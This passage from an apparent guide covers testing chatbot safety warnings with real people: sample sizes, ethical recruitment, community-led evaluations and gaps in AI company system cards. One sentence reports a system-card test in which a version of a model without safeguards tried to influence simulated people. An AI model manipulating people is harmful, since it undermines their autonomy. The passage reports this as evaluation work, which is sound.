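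5. Test with real people. Caregivers hear a story about an ill child, ask the chatbot about it on the kind of phone they use at home, and say what they would do next. Nurses agree on the right answer beforehand. Some caregivers get the same story without the chatbot, and some stories describe a mild illness, to show how often the warning sends people in for nothing.
6. Release the chatbot in stages. People may act differently when the child is their own and it is two in the morning. The clinics can switch the chatbot on at a few sites at a time, in random order, and compare how ill the children are when they arrive. Families everywhere keep the nurse's number, and an independent doctor can halt the release.
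7. Monitor by group after launch. Nurses ask the families of seriously ill children whether they consulted the chatbot and what it told them. Health workers ask the same on home visits, to find families who never came in. The clinics split the answers by language, distance and reading skill. They repeat the phone inspection and the simulated conversations whenever the developer changes the model, and the test with caregivers after a major change.

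In this example, monitoring would detect a fault only after some children had arrived too late, so it is a poor substitute for testing with people, even for a developer with little money.

### How many people to recruit

As with medicines, the clinics should set the pass mark before they see any results. Say that at least 75% of caregivers who read with difficulty must decide to go to the clinic at once, and that the clinics expect the true figure to be 85%. They want an 80% chance of passing if they are right, and they use the usual two-sided 5% test to guard against a lucky result. The number of people they need is

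n = [(1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.85 − 0.75)]² ≈ 132

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing. To pass, at least 109 of the 132 caregivers (83%) must make the right choice. If the warning works for only 75% of caregivers, it has about a 3% chance of passing. If it works for 80%, it will still fail about three times in four, because reliably distinguishing 80% from 75% would take about 560 people.

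All 132 participants must belong to the group in question. If caregivers who read with difficulty make up 5% of the chatbot's users, a random sample of 132 users would include six or seven on average. A random sample of 2,640 would include 132 on average, but about half of the time it would include fewer. The clinics would do better to recruit these caregivers directly, for example in waiting rooms, at vaccination days and in adult literacy classes.

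When a safeguard must pass a test in each of several groups, each group needs more people than a single-group test would. If the clinics serve five language groups and test 132 caregivers from each, a warning that works for 85% of caregivers in every group has an 80% chance of passing each test but about a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Testing about 213 people per group would raise that chance to 80%.

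Suppose the warning fails its first test, with 96 right choices out of 132. The recordings show that 25 of the 36 caregivers who chose wrongly never mentioned the dangerous symptom, so no warning appeared. Simulated parents had volunteered it every time. The developer changes the chatbot to ask about the main danger signs before it gives any advice. The clinics must recruit 132 new caregivers, because the first group has heard the stories. This time 114 choose correctly, and the warning passes.

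They can't repeat this indefinitely. If the warning works for 75% of people and the developer's changes make no difference, it has about a 3% chance of passing each test, and about a 25% chance of passing at least once in ten. The clinics should publish every attempt, including the failures.

### Recruiting people without harming them

Testing a safeguard with the people it is for, as designers usually learn to do, can hurt those at high risk. Many of them have lived through trauma, and a study can make them relive it. *Supporting the Digital Safety of At-Risk Users*, by Matthews, Bursztein and colleagues, draws on more than nine years of research at Google with groups such as survivors of abuse by a partner, political campaign staff and young people. The researchers advise weighing the alternatives before involving at-risk participants, and not relying on them to settle small design questions.

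The clinics could follow the same advice. Any adult can show whether the nurse's number is big enough to tap. Nurses can explain why parents arrive late, so no one needs to interview a mother whose child died. Only people who read with difficulty can show whether they understand the spoken warning, so the clinics should test the warning with them.

Testing a safeguard with one vulnerable group doesn't show that it will work for another. In an example from Matthews and colleagues, someone whose partner checks her phone may need to delete a single entry from her browsing history, because an empty history would make him suspicious, while an activist facing arrest may need to wipe everything at once. Matthews and colleagues also warn against assuming that one person controls each device, and this applies to contacting research participants too. A follow-up call about a study of abuse could reach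 the abuser, so researchers should ask each participant which number is safe and when to call it.

Professionals can sometimes play the person at risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes a test by the company Mpathic, in which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Mpathic also tested six leading models on conversations about eating disorders. The models mostly handled explicit talk of suicide well but missed hints, such as an eating disorder that the user presented as discipline or fitness. Clinicians know how patients hint at such things, and a simulated user may not reproduce those hints. But clinicians playing the role are fluent, calm and not in danger. Mpathic also earns money from the companies whose models it rates.

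Payment can also put pressure on people. Seshadri and colleagues paid participants the same amount in all four countries and considered that fair, but it buys far more in Kenya than in the United States. A large enough reward can be hard to refuse, as the Kenyan court held about the iris scans. Paying too little excludes people who can't afford a morning off work. The clinics could pay a local wage for the time, plus travel and data costs, and pay in full anyone who stops halfway. They should also read the consent form aloud, because a written form would exclude the people they most need.

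### Local partners and community evaluations

People who aren't on a recruitment website have to be recruited through someone they know. The recruitment website Prolific had too few people in Nigeria, so Seshadri and colleagues asked participants there to bring in others. This method reaches people quickly, but friends tend to resemble each other, so starting from several unconnected people gives a better mix. These people could come from a clinic, a farmers' cooperative or a women's savings group.

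Local organisations can also decide what to test. In 2025 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) asked people working on harms from AI what they needed, and received submissions from practitioners in 60 countries. According to UNDP's *AI Trust and Safety Re-Imagination Programme*, 14% of the submissions were mainly about languages for which AI systems have little data, and those from Africa emphasised community-led solutions. The 17 projects that UNDP chose to support include Ushahidi, which began in Kenya, the Trust & Safety Africa Academy in Ghana and Tattle in India. Several build datasets and tests for languages that AI companies cover badly.

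Tattle had earlier built a collection of posts in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English for detecting gendered abuse, and South Asian women and LGBTQ people decided which posts were abusive. Native speakers who knew the local culture labelled AfriHate, a similar collection in 15 African languages. A high score on such a collection shows that a filter recognises what the community considers abuse, which a translated English test can't show. UNDP describes its projects' plans but not their results, so there is still little evidence that community-run tests lead to better safeguards.

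A developer could easily use a local partner only to find participants. The partner has more influence if it helps set the pass mark and is allowed to publish the results, whatever they are. If the clinics' nurses could publish the result of 96 out of 132, the developer would have a strong reason to fix the warning.

### Automated checks of request pages

Software can do part of the inspection when the safeguard is a web page. For *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) built an AI agent that visits data brokers' websites and looks for the page where Californians can request their own data. The agent records each obstacle on the way, such as a privacy policy that mentions an email address but never gives it.

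The researchers started with 456 websites. On 100 of them, a person in California went through the same process with her own data so they could check the agent's findings. The agent detected several kinds of obstruction well and explained its reasons well, but it often failed to finish the process because it got stuck on forms or on puzzles that websites use to keep out software. It also had trouble judging how visible things were on the page. The researchers conclude that such audits still benefit from human oversight.

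An agent like this could check hundreds of pages every month and alert a regulator when one gets harder to use. It can't show how many people give up, because it reads fluently and never tires. A page it can't complete deserves a closer look, but someone who reads with difficulty may still be unable to complete a page that the agent can. The human check also stopped before submitting any request, so it doesn't show whether the brokers would have answered.

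### What AI companies publish

The large AI companies publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model, with each major release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on users under 18, which reports that the model improved on its predecessor in all six categories scored, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI built the tests from some of the hardest real conversations it had seen, and warns that the scores don't show how often problems occur in normal use.

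These scores measure what the model writes. The same section lists safeguards that depend on people, including break reminders and tools for parents, but it doesn't report how many teenagers take the breaks or how many parents use the tools. It also doesn't describe any test with teenagers.

OpenAI's earlier work on mental health had the same gap. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that clinicians helped OpenAI teach the model to recognise distress. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the share of acceptable replies in difficult mental health conversations rose from 27% to 93% between the August and October 2025 versions. That is a large improvement, but a language model graded the replies, and the figure doesn't measure whether anyone in distress went on to get help.

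Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 groups its safety tests mostly by subject, such as child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and elections. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's output quality varies by language. In one test, a version of the model without safeguards tried to influence people, and Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. The same caution would apply to any claim that a warning works because simulated users heeded it.

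Anthropic shows a helpline banner to suicidal users. To find out whether the banner protects them, Anthropic would need to know what share of users at risk see it, contact a helpline and get through. It would also need to know whether that share is lower for people who use the chatbot in a second language.

Outside groups fill in some of what is missing. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. It rated the risk unacceptable and concluded that the companies had focused on preventing suicide, while teenagers need help with many other conditions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how transparent and verifiable three companies' system cards are. Outsiders can test a chatbot's answers, but they can't see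 which users clicked on a banner.

Companies could publish some of this evidence without recruiting participants. OpenAI could count how many teenagers stop chatting within five minutes of a break reminder, and compare the result with that of a randomly chosen group who get the reminder half an hour later.
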